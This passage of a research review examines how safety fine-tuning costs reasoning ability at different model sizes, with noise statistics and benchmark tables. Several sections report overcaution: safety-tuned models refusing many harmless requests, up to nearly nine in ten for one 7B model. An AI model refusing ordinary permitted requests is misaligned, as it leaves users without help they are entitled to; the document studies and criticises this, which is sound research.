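A step at a right angle to the best direction for reasoning avoids harm only if it is very small, because that direction changes as the weights move. Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining damage has an upper limit that grows with the sum of the squared learning rates over all the steps. This gives a reason to prefer small steps even when the total distance is the same. A hundred steps of size 1 and a thousand steps of size 0.1 cover the same distance, but the squares add up to 100 for the larger steps and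 10 for the smaller ones. The proof covers only steps that the method has corrected, so it doesn't guarantee that a low learning rate will make ordinary safety tuning harmless.

Before calculating the reasoning direction, the method discards the reasoning problems that conflict most with safety, because protecting them would shrink the safety step too much. This may leave the abilities most at risk from safety training with the least protection.

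Sun and colleagues averaged each model's scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. Safety training lowered the average from 65.5 to 64.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model and raised it from 73.4 to 73.8 for a 14-billion-parameter one. When they applied the method to DeepSeek-R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters, its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

Their claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax is too strong. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a test built from competitive programming problems, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, or ten problems out of 166. The average doesn't show this drop because other scores rose. The training also included mathematics and programming problems, which could have improved those skills and masked some of the damage from the safety training. A fairer comparison would be with the same model trained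 on those problems alone. Still, both protective measures seem to have helped. Scores on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench were 2.5 and 1.2 points lower without the correction to the safety step, and 2.5 and 3.6 points lower without the mathematics and programming problems.

The larger drawback was over-refusal. On three sets of harmless requests that look suspicious, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% before safety training and 47.7% after it. Sun and colleagues then added harmless requests to the training and rewarded the model for recognizing and answering them. This reduced false refusals to 22.3% but lowered the average safety score by about 3 points. Judging by its safety scores, the model in the reasoning comparison was the version that refused 47.7%. Its mathematics scores were excellent, but many users would have found it worse than the original.

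### Below seven billion parameters

Someone who thinks size matters can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that most of it comes from models with at least seven billion parameters. A good recipe may need spare capacity that a seven-billion-parameter model has and a one-billion-parameter model lacks. *Safety Tax* tested no model smaller than 32 billion parameters, and Jia and colleagues reported no reasoning results below seven billion.

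One experiment with a smaller model supports the recipe view. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer. This three-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 93.0% on a set of 200 mathematics problems before this training. Their method, ESPG, makes 30 copies of the model with random noise in the weights, scores each copy's answers, and moves the model towards the changes that scored well. An extra term pulls the weights back towards their starting values. They compared ESPG with a version without this term and with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that reinforces whichever of several answers to a prompt score above average.

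| Version of VibeThinker-3B | Mathematics | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.0% | 15.4% |
| ESPG | 92.5% | 9.9% |
| ESPG without the pull | 91.5% | 13.8% |
| GRPO | 88.0% | 15.2% |

After ESPG training, the model solved one fewer math problem out of 200 and was noticeably safer. After GRPO training, it solved ten fewer, with no clear difference in safety. The loss thus varied widely for one small model, and reinforcement learning does not always preserve ability. But Latif and colleagues trained each version only once, and ESPG used 30 prompts while GRPO used 1,000, so the two runs differed in more than the method. The comparison with and without the pull is better controlled. The pull improved safety, and the two versions differed by only two math problems.

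Keeping a model close to its starting weights is an older idea. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* averaged a model's weights from before and after preference training, which recovers some of the forgotten ability but loses some of the alignment.

Sun and colleagues tested an even smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1. With their method, its average over the same five tests rose from 45.9 to 47.4, mostly because it solved eleven more HumanEval problems. With five rival methods, the change in the average ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 2.5. These losses are small for a model this size, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that small models necessarily lose much capability.

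The small model's final answers were about as safe as those of the larger models, but its reasoning was worse. On one safety test that also checks whether the reasoning handles the danger correctly, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning passed 31% of the time, compared with 78% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model may have learned to refuse without really working out what was dangerous, which would fit the evidence that small models learn cruder preferences. If so, it would probably also refuse many harmless requests, but the study's main comparison of false refusals covers only the 7-billion-parameter model. The smaller model also trained on half as many prompts, so its size may not fully explain its weaker reasoning.

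LoRA has a less encouraging record at this scale. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied it to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, it no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. They attribute this to the task, because the model doesn't do long reasoning and they were trying to preserve instruction following, which they think is simpler and therefore spread over fewer directions. But it was also by far the smallest model they tested, and one experiment can't show whether the task or the size was responsible. Their theory also allows for a size effect. If reasoning in a small model is spread over fewer directions than in a large one, D is smaller, and the same LoRA update can do more damage. Canale's smallest models also often lost too much capability with LoRA.

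The recipe could therefore account for most of the cost at eight billion parameters, while a one-billion-parameter model has fewer good recipes. To test this, researchers would need to tune the recipe separately for each size and compare only models with the same violation rate and the same false refusal rate, which none of these groups did.

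## The view that many reported costs are noise

Some of the losses reported after safety tuning amount to a small number of test questions. VibeThinker-3B solved one fewer problem out of 200 after one kind of training and ten fewer after another. The 1.7-point loss on GPQA-Diamond in Jia and colleagues' experiment is about three questions. People who study evaluation often doubt that differences this small mean anything. A model can gain or lose a few questions because of which questions are on the test, which random numbers were used in training, or how a script extracted the answer from the text. If a loss arose this way, it doesn't need to be explained by the model's size or training recipe.

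### Error bars for a score and for a loss

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Suppose that a model would get a share p of the larger set right, and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A single score has an average of p. It lies 1 − p above that average with probability p, and p below it with probability 1 − p, so its variance is

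p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A model's measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of its true accuracy, p, about 95% of the time. For a model that is right half the time, the standard error on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond is 3.6 points, so this range extends about 7 points above and below 50%.

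A measured drop in capability is the difference between two scores, so it includes the errors of both. If the two versions of a model answer separate sets of n questions, the variances of their scores add up, and the standard error of the difference is about √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the approximate accuracy of both versions.

Researchers normally give both versions the same questions, though, and most of the results don't change. Count +1 for each question that the model used to get right and now gets wrong, −1 for each that it newly gets right, and 0 for the rest. The average of these numbers is the capability cost δ. If a share f of the questions switch between right and wrong, the variance is f − δ², and

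standard error of a paired difference = √((f − δ²)/n)

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison to detect damage from quantization and other ways of making models more efficient to run. In that setting, accuracy is usually around 50% and about 10% of results switch, so the unpaired formula overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2.

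The same net loss can be stronger or weaker evidence of damage, depending on how many problems switched between right and wrong. VibeThinker-3B's net loss of ten problems could mean that it lost ten and gained none. If losses and gains were equally likely, ten switches would all be losses about once in 1,000 tries, so this would be strong evidence of damage. The model could also have lost 20 problems and gained 10, which would be weaker evidence because at least 20 of 30 switches would be losses about once in 20 tries.

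### How many questions a one-point drop needs

Researchers usually want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm and at least an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real drop. The number of questions they need is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where V is the variance of the difference on a single question. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the power. For a one-point drop, δ is 0.01. With separate questions and accuracy near 50%, V is 0.5 and n is about 39,000. With the same questions and 10% of results switching, V is 0.1 and n is about 7,800.

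Most of the common benchmarks are far smaller. The table lists the smallest drop, in points, that each could reliably detect, calculated by rearranging the formula.

| Test | Questions | Separate questions | Same questions, 10% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | 36 | 16 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 15 | 7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 14 | 6 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| MMLU | about 14,000 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

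Only MMLU can detect a one-point drop, and only with a paired comparison. Some groups lose that precision by using fewer questions to save money. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) estimates MMLU scores from 100 chosen questions with an average error of just under 2 points, which is impressive for ranking models but too coarse to measure most score drops from safety training.

With separate questions, the number needed is highest when accuracy is 50%. At 90%, detecting a one-point drop still takes about 14,000 questions, more than ten times the size of GSM8K. But a 10% switching rate is probably too low for safety tuning, which, unlike compression, is meant to change a model's behaviour. At 20%, the number of paired questions needed doubles to about 15,700. Unrelated models agree even less. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared models on public leaderboards and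 found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of about two, not five. Even with pairing, MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions were too few to reliably detect 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten. The count rose to 6 after the paper accounted for questions in the same subject being related.

According to *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), the usual error bars are much too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and AIME has only 30. A model that solves none of them has a standard error of exactly zero, as if its true ability were known perfectly. If 10% of results switch between right and wrong, that is only three problems. Even if all three switched from right to wrong, this would happen by chance one time in eight, assuming a switch in either direction is equally likely.

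Measuring whether small models lose more than large ones is harder still, because it means comparing two drops in score, each with its own error. If 10% of results switch in each model, and the switches in one are unrelated to those in the other, V doubles to 0.2. Detecting a one-point gap would then take about 15,700 questions, more than MMLU has. On GSM8K, the gap would have to be about 3.4 points to be detectable.

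### Answers that change from run to run

These calculations treat a model's answer to a question as fixed, but reasoning models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. The two variances add up to the total variance. Averaging several attempts at each question reduces only the prediction noise.

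Miller works through the case of a 198-question test, the size of GPQA Diamond, with questions of every difficulty and two models that find broadly the same ones hard. With one answer per question, the smallest drop the test can reliably detect is about 13 points. With ten answers per question it is about 7. (His own figures, 13.2 and 7.5, are slightly too high because of an arithmetic slip in the variance.)

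*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores vary for models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Two runs of the same model could therefore easily differ by two or three problems out of 30. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, its standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

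The spread between runs still understates the uncertainty, because every run uses the same questions. For a score of 28.7% on 30 questions, the spread across ten runs was 4.8 points, but the standard error formula gives 8.3 because it allows for a different choice of questions. For the same reason, *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that handle images, warns against using its reported standard deviations to compare models. Those were below 0.5 points across three runs of an 8-billion-parameter model.

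Hochlehnert and colleagues also changed the conditions of the test:

- Temperature, the setting for how randomly a model picks its next token, moved scores by up to 15 points.
- Running the same model on different computer clusters moved AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 7-billion one.
- Two evaluation programs gave one 7-billion-parameter model averages of 22.2 and 17.7 on the same problems, though they agreed exactly on a smaller model.
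- Instruction-tuned models did worse when the prompt left out the formatting they had trained with, and a low limit on answer length cut off reasoning before it reached an answer.

Comparing a new score with one copied from another group's paper can therefore show a large loss even when ability hasn't changed. Some published gains seem to have arisen in a similar way, so reported losses on these tests deserve the same suspicion. The developers of Open-RS, a set of 1.5-billion-parameter models with extra reinforcement learning, had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. Under uniform conditions, Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement over the starting model. DeepScaleR, a more heavily trained related model, did keep its gains, scoring 37.0% on AIME 2024.

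### Training the same model twice

Retesting the same model doesn't show how much its score depends on chance in training. A random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new weights, so two runs that differ only in the seed produce different models. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) measured how much scores vary between seeds in 7-billion-parameter models and recommended accepting an improvement only if it is larger than that variation.

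The variation can be small. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) trained Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, three times and found standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.2 points, depending on the test. In *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026), the standard deviations across three runs of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B were below one point. But the variation was larger in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents try to improve a model's training. Most standard deviations for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model were between 1 and 3 points, and the largest were 5.6 in mathematics and 6.9 in programming.

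While training models to reason in Greek, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*) spent weeks building better datasets to fix what looked like a lack of progress. Then they retrained one model, which has 36 billion parameters but uses only about four billion for each token, changing only the seed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down. They calculated that confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40 runs of each recipe. That number is very uncertain because they had only three runs from which to estimate the standard deviation, which they put at 4.4 points with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7.

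Seed variation published for one experiment therefore can't simply be applied to another. It also matters more when researchers compare score drops at two model sizes, as they can with models trained on STAR-1, because each drop depends on a separate training run. If the drop has a standard deviation of 2 points at each size, the difference between the two drops has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A one-billion-parameter model could then appear to lose 5 points more than an eight-billion-parameter one by chance alone.

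Developers may be able to check for noise with less compute than retraining takes, by comparing checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Signal and Noise* that the ARC-Challenge score of a one-billion-parameter model varied within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of pretraining. They also trained 20 more models of this size, varying only the starting weights or the order of the data. If a test's scores varied a lot between these models, they also tended to vary a lot between the late checkpoints of a single run. A developer could average the scores of the last few checkpoints of a safety-tuning run, although the study covered pretraining, and fine-tuning may behave differently.

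### Models with little to lose

A multiple-choice test hides losses in a model that is mostly guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses the rest at random:

accuracy = k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.25 + 0.75k

On a four-choice test, a model that scores 27% can answer only about 2.7% of the questions without guessing. If safety tuning removed that ability entirely, its score would fall by just 2 points. A model that scores 70% can answer 60% without guessing, and losing a tenth of those answers would lower its score by 4.5 points. The stronger model's score would fall more than twice as far, even though the weaker model had lost everything. This bias makes it harder to show that small models lose more, because the smallest models are the most likely to start near chance.

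Solving the formula for k corrects for guessing:

k = (accuracy − 0.25)/0.75

The correction makes scores easier to compare, but it multiplies the standard error by 4/3. For a model that scores 27% on GPQA Diamond, the corrected score k is 2.7% with a standard error of 4.2 points, so the test can't show whether the model knows any of the answers. Models also rule out some options before guessing, which the formula doesn't account for.

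The lowest possible score on a test with open answers is zero. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the instruct version of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 1.3% on AIME 2024, which is less than half a problem out of 30 on average. Safety training could not visibly lower a score that is already so close to zero.

One way to avoid the floor is to measure the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, whether or not it would have given that answer. Heineman and colleagues used bits-per-byte, the negative logarithm of that probability divided by the length of the answer. They divided the spread in scores among different one-billion-parameter models by the variation in a single model's score between checkpoints. On GSM8K, this ratio was 1.2 with ordinary accuracy and 7.0 with bits-per-byte. On MBPP, a test of basic Python, it rose from 2.0 to 41.8. However, these were pretrained models, and after preference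 training bits-per-byte would be as hard to interpret as perplexity.

### Points, percentages and errors

If a small model falls from 40% to 36% on a four-option test and a large one falls from 80% to 74%, two researchers could disagree about which model lost more, even with perfect measurements.

| Measure of the loss | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 4 | 6 |
| Share of the original score lost | 10% | 7.5% |
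| Share of known answers lost, corrected for guessing | 27% | 11% |
| Increase in wrong answers | 7% | 30% |

The small model did worse by the two middle measures and the large one by the other two. All four measures are valid. Someone who relies on the model's answers may care most about how many more errors they will see, while someone testing a theory of forgetting probably wants the share of knowledge that was lost. Readers can work out all four if a paper gives both models' scores before and after training.

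### Right answers that score as wrong

Benchmarks usually use a script to find the model's answer, for example in a final line with a set wording. If fine-tuning makes the model less likely to write that line, the score falls even when the reasoning is correct.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos tracked how often their Qwen model left out the requested answer line on Greek mathematics problems. After training, its score fell from 92.9 to 83.3, and it left out the line on 18% of problems. When it did write the line, it scored 95.8, against 96.0 for the original model. Those scores may be close partly because the model followed the format more often on easy problems, but format failures probably account for much of the apparent loss. The failure rate also varied by seed. It was 41% in the run that scored 68.7, and 10% and 3% in the two better runs.

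A problem with the answer format can also look like a robust finding. All 12 fine-tuned models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared on commonsense questions seemed to have got worse, by 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same questions in a more restricted answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points.

Refusals after safety tuning also count as wrong answers, as they did in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's programming tests. If the model adds a warning after its answer, a script that takes the last number in the text could extract the wrong one.

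Measurements of safety have similar faults. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of one to eight billion parameters on harmless tasks. Some tasks required one-letter or one-word answers, and models trained on them began answering safety questions the same way. Llama Guard, Meta's automated judge of unsafe content, classed many of these meaningless replies as unsafe, so models that had become less fluent were measured as less safe. Conclusions also changed with the choice of safety test and judge. These faults make it harder to compare capability losses at equal levels of safety, because two models with the same measured violation rate may not be equally safe.

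### What noise can't explain

Noise is a poor explanation for the largest losses. In *Safety Tax*, s1.1-32B solved 214 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH-500 after training on DirectRefusal. Chance variation in the questions or the seed could not plausibly produce a drop that large, though refusals may account for part of it.

Smaller losses can become clear when researchers combine tests. After SafeChain training, the same model solved 3 fewer problems on AIME, 14 fewer on GPQA and 21 fewer on MATH-500. The AIME result means nothing alone, and the other two are only moderately convincing. In total, the model solved 38 fewer of the 728 problems. Even if one answer in five had switched between right and wrong, the standard error of the total would be about 12 problems, so the combined loss is roughly three times its standard error. This standard error accounts only for chance variation across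 questions, not across training runs.

Comparing two models' results question by question, called pairing, also helps distinguish small drops from noise. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B with more heavily quantized internal calculations, which scored 0.79% lower across several datasets. Unpaired error bars would have made this look like noise, but with pairing they found that an unchanged model would show a drop this large only about twice in 100,000 tests. With enough questions, they could detect drops of 0.3%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos combined 15 training runs to confirm a 6.9-point effect of their training recipe, even though the effect was smaller than the gap between their best and worst seeds.

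Losses that recur in different laboratories are also hard to explain by chance. If safety tuning had no effect, scores should rise about as often as they fall, and the probability that ten independent experiments would all show a loss is about 1 in 1,000. But experiments that share a scoring method can share its faults, as happened with the 12 Greek models, and several benchmark scores from one training run aren't independent experiments. Published results may also be biased toward losses, because researchers who propose a way to reduce the safety tax need a baseline that shows it.

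The noise argument applies just as much to claims that a method causes no loss. A study that finds a 1-point loss, with a 95% interval from a 3-point gain to a 5-point loss, has not shown that the training caused any harm, but it has not ruled out a serious loss either. The whole interval has to be close to zero to support a claim of almost no loss. Many comparisons on AIME, HumanEval or GPQA Diamond are too small to produce such a narrow interval, so some of the small models that seemed unaffected may have lost a few points without anyone noticing.

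### A standard for a credible estimate

A believable estimate of what safety tuning costs a small model would meet these conditions:

- Both versions answer the same questions with the same software, hardware and prompt format, and the study reports both scores and a paired 95% interval.
- The tests, alone or combined, have enough questions to detect a loss of the size the study claims to have found or ruled out.
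- On tests as small as AIME, each model takes the test at least ten times, as Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend.
- The developer repeats the training with several seeds at every model size. Three runs are enough to expose a serious problem but not to measure the variation accurately.
- Every model starts well above chance.
- Refusals, cut-off answers and answers in the wrong format appear separately from wrong answers.

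Training a small model repeatedly need not take much compute. The STAR-1 fine-tuning in Jia and colleagues' study took only about 20 updates, so ten runs would take about 200.

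## The same safety training applied to models of different sizes

Giving models of different sizes the same safety training is the most direct way to test whether small size itself causes the loss. Several groups have come close to running this experiment, mostly on reasoning models that DeepSeek published in early 2025. DeepSeek made them by training Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on the output of its much larger model, R1.

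### A thousand examples at five sizes

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained five of these models on the same 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a reasoned answer. They began with about 41,000 distinct requests from 18 sources. GPT-4o sorted the requests into eight categories of harm, and DeepSeek-R1 answered each one using the written policy for its category. GPT-4o then scored every answer for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 answers got full marks on all three, and the team cut these to 1,000 while keeping a balance of topics and sources.

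Training ran through the data five times and updated all of each model's weights. Each model then answered every question on five reasoning and knowledge tests once, using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The first column of losses comes from the averages Wang and colleagues published. The other two are new calculations from their scores on each test. As before, a positive number means the score fell.

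| Model | Cost, average of five tests | Cost without AIME | Cost on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.2 | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| 7B | 3.0 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| 8B | 1.1 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 14B | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.4 |
| 32B | −1.3 | −3.3 | −1.2 |

On the published averages, the 7-billion-parameter model lost the most, and the smallest model lost about as much as the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Only the 32-billion-parameter model, which improved, fits the idea that larger models lose less.

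These averages depend heavily on AIME, which has only 30 problems. All five tests count equally, so one AIME problem moves the average as much as about 400 MMLU-Pro questions. The smallest model solved two fewer AIME problems after training, a drop of 6.7 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues had already found a standard deviation of 4.8 points when retesting the same model with no change to it. Without AIME, the smallest model's average rises slightly after training, and the 14-billion-parameter model has the largest loss.

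The other small tests don't show a size effect either. On GPQA Diamond, the smallest and largest models answered 9 and 10 more questions correctly after safety training, while the three in between answered 6 to 11 fewer correctly. Across the 892 questions in AIME, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval, the four smaller models answered 4, 14, 10 and 19 fewer correctly, in order of size, and the largest answered 17 more. If one answer in five switched between right and wrong, the standard error would be about 13 questions, so none of these overall changes is clearly different from zero.

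### A loss of knowledge in the smallest model

MMLU-Pro is the only one of the five tests with enough questions (about 12,000) to measure a loss of around one point. It also tests knowledge more than the mathematics and programming tests do. Only the smallest model's score fell, by 1.3 points, while the others rose by between 0.3 and 1.2. Even if the model's answers before and after training were unrelated, the standard error of the change would be only about 0.6 points. The choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, though chance variation in training still could.

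Wang and colleagues also trained the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models on three other datasets. Two came from SafeChain, the dataset that cost s1.1-32B about 7 points. The third was a version of STAR-1 with examples that GPT-4o had marked lower. Calculating the costs in the same way gives this comparison:

| Safety data | Average cost, 1.5B / 7B | Without AIME, 1.5B / 7B | MMLU-Pro, 1.5B / 7B |
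|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 2.9 / −0.2 | 1.1 / 1.5 | 1.7 / 1.9 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 4.2 / 0.7 | 1.2 / 1.7 | 2.4 / 0.6 |
| STAR-1, lower-marked examples | 2.6 / 2.7 | 1.6 / 0.8 | 1.7 / 0.2 |
| STAR-1 | 1.2 / 3.0 | −0.2 / 2.1 | 1.3 / −0.5 |

When AIME is included, the smaller model loses six times as much as the larger one after training on 40,000 SafeChain examples. Most of its loss comes from solving five fewer AIME problems than before, while the larger model happened to solve one more. Without AIME, the larger model loses slightly more.

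The results on MMLU-Pro are more consistent. The smaller model lost between 1.3 and 2.4 points with every dataset, an average of 1.8, and the larger one lost an average of about 0.6. Each model's four losses are measured from the same score from before training, so they are not independent. If the smaller model's original score was too high by luck, all four of its losses are too large. But the standard error of that score is only about 0.4 points, so this could probably explain only part of the loss.

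GPQA Diamond scores also allow a rough comparison at three sizes. In *Safety Tax*, training on 1,000 SafeChain examples lowered the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score by 1.01 points, or two questions. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the same number of examples lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by one question and the 7-billion-parameter model's by three. The two groups used different training settings, but these results show no sign that the loss on graduate-level science depends on model size.

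### What one run per model can support

The MMLU-Pro results could support the view that small size is itself the problem, as could how much more the smallest model had to change. Safety training raised its average safety score from 36% to 90%, while the largest model went from 68% to 96%. The smallest model improved about twice as much but still gave unsafe answers more than twice as often. Making it as safe as the others would take more training or better data, and more training might reduce its ability further.

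The evidence that the training recipe matters is at least as good. Depending on the dataset, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost an average of 1.2 to 4.2 points, while the average change for the 7-billion model ranged from a small gain to a loss of 3.0 points. A good recipe may also matter more in a small model. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning from their training examples and kept only the final answers, the average safety score was 36 points lower at 1.5 billion parameters, 14 points lower at 7 billion and 5 points lower at 8 billion. Removing the reasoning did no harm in ordinary instruct models, even at 1.5 billion.

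One objection is that each model had only one training run on each dataset. Jia and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on STAR-1, with larger batches and about half as many updates as Wang and colleagues. They found no average loss on their tests, while Wang and colleagues found an average loss of 3.0 on theirs. On AIME 2024, which both groups used, the score rose by 0.6 points in one experiment and fell by 6.7 in the other. That 7.3-point difference is larger than most of the differences between model sizes.

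The results may not apply to other models either. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the STAR-1 answers, and all five models had learned to reason from its outputs, so the new examples were probably close to what the models already wrote. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered reasoning performance in s1.1-7B, which belongs to another family of reasoning models. Repeating the training would quickly resolve some of this uncertainty. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight A5000 graphics cards, so ten runs would take less than eight hours.

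### Fifteen thousand refusals

In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the same five models on 15,000 harmful requests. Two-thirds were plain requests and the rest were jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. DeepSeek-R1 again wrote the reasoning and the answers, and every answer was a refusal. The models went through the data once, at half the learning rate Wang and colleagues used. In testing, the researchers averaged scores over several answers per question, which should be more reliable than scoring a single greedy answer.

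They also tested the models on XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 dangerous ones. The reasoning losses in the table are new calculations from the models' scores on AIME, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. The refusal rates count only complete refusals.

| Model | Reasoning cost | Without AIME | Harmless refused, before → after | Harmful refused, after | Separation |
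|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 1.9 | 0.7 | 18.0% → 72.0% | 85.5% | 0.5 |
| 7B | 1.0 | 0.3 | 8.4% → 88.8% | 98.0% | 0.8 |
| 8B | 0.8 | 1.1 | 6.8% → 35.6% | 87.0% | 1.5 |
| 14B | −1.2 | 0.0 | 4.8% → 23.6% | 87.0% | 1.8 |
| 32B | 1.1 | 0.3 | 4.8% → 18.8% | 81.0% | 1.8 |

The losses in reasoning are small at every size. The smallest model lost the most, but most of its loss again comes from AIME. All five models got slightly worse at programming. The largest solved one fewer of LiveCodeBench's 166 problems, and the others solved three to six fewer.

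Zhang and colleagues conclude that general performance was on par with the original models or slightly better. Their averages look better partly because they include TruthfulQA, on which every model improved by 3 to 8 points. Some of the averages are also wrong. The smallest model's reported average falls by 0.1 points, but averaging its five scores gives a fall of 0.9.

The increase in false refusals is far more serious, and the paper wrongly describes it as slight. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model refused almost nine in ten harmless requests. The smaller models refused many more harmless requests than the larger ones, even when they refused about the same share of harmful ones. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models both refused 87% of harmful requests, but the 8-billion model refused 36% of harmless ones and the 14-billion model refused 24%. The smallest model refused 72%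 of harmless requests and slightly fewer harmful ones than either of those two models.

The last column gives the separation between the two bell curves of danger scores described earlier. This is the distance between their centres in standard deviations, calculated here from the two refusal rates. Refusing everything more often doesn't improve a model's separation. The separation rises from 0.5 in the smallest model to 1.8 in the 14-billion-parameter one and then stops rising. This supports Meta's explanation of why its smaller Llama was harder to make both safe and helpful.

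However, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models had very different results despite being almost the same size. The 1.5- and 7-billion models descend from Qwen models specialized in mathematics, and the other three from general-purpose models. Before safety training, the 7-billion model had a separation of 1.0, as good as the larger models. Training improved the separation in all three general-purpose models but in neither of the mathematical ones. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from what the models learned earlier.

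In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company China Unicom tested the same DeepSeek models in Chinese and found a similar order. They asked the models multiple-choice questions about which content was risky. Before any extra safety tuning, accuracy was 54% at 1.5 billion parameters, 67% at 7 billion, 76% at 8 billion and 82% at 14 billion, and hardly higher at 32 or 70 billion. The results suggest that the small models were already worse at recognizing risky content. But because these are the same models as before, the test can't separate the effect of size from the effect of which base model each was built from.

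Training on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones can reduce false refusals. Wang and colleagues noticed the same problem after STAR-1 training and added up to 915 such requests, each with a proper answer. In the two models they tested, the share of harmless requests that the models didn't refuse rose from 69% to 78%. The average safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%, and reasoning improved by about a point.

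### Mostly harmless training data, from 2 to 70 billion parameters

With a different mix of data, the larger models refused more harmless requests. In *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 pretrained models from seven families on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests paired with refusals. This table shows some of the results on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models often refuse, and on the harmful requests in XSTest.

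| Family | Sizes compared | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B / 9B | 29% / 36% | 17% / 4% |
| Llama 2 | 7B / 70B | 26% / 54% | 2% / 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B / 70B | 47% / 71% | 1% / 0% |
| Falcon | 7B / 40B | 39% / 75% | 5% / 1% |

In all seven families, the largest model refused more of these harmless requests than the smallest and answered fewer of the harmful ones. The same 200 safety examples seem to have made the large models more cautious about both kinds of request. This fits Meta's experience that a smaller model needs a higher proportion of safety data to become comparably safe. The small models' lower refusal rate on harmless requests doesn't show that they were better at telling the two kinds apart, because they also answered more of the harmful ones. In several families, the largest and smallest models differed too little in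 safety to show how much more cautious the larger one had become.

The difference from the RealSafe-R1 models may come from the training data. Those models were trained only on refusals, and the smallest ones learned to refuse almost everything that sounded dangerous. Here, nine in ten training examples were ordinary requests with ordinary answers, which may have been enough to keep a small model from refusing too broadly.

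Si and colleagues also tried putting a short explanation before each refusal in the training data. When GPT-4 wrote these explanations, the share of XSTest's harmless requests that Llama 2 refused fell from 36% to 4% for the 70-billion-parameter model and from 26% to 8% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The larger model improved more in six of the seven families, though it usually had more false refusals to begin with.

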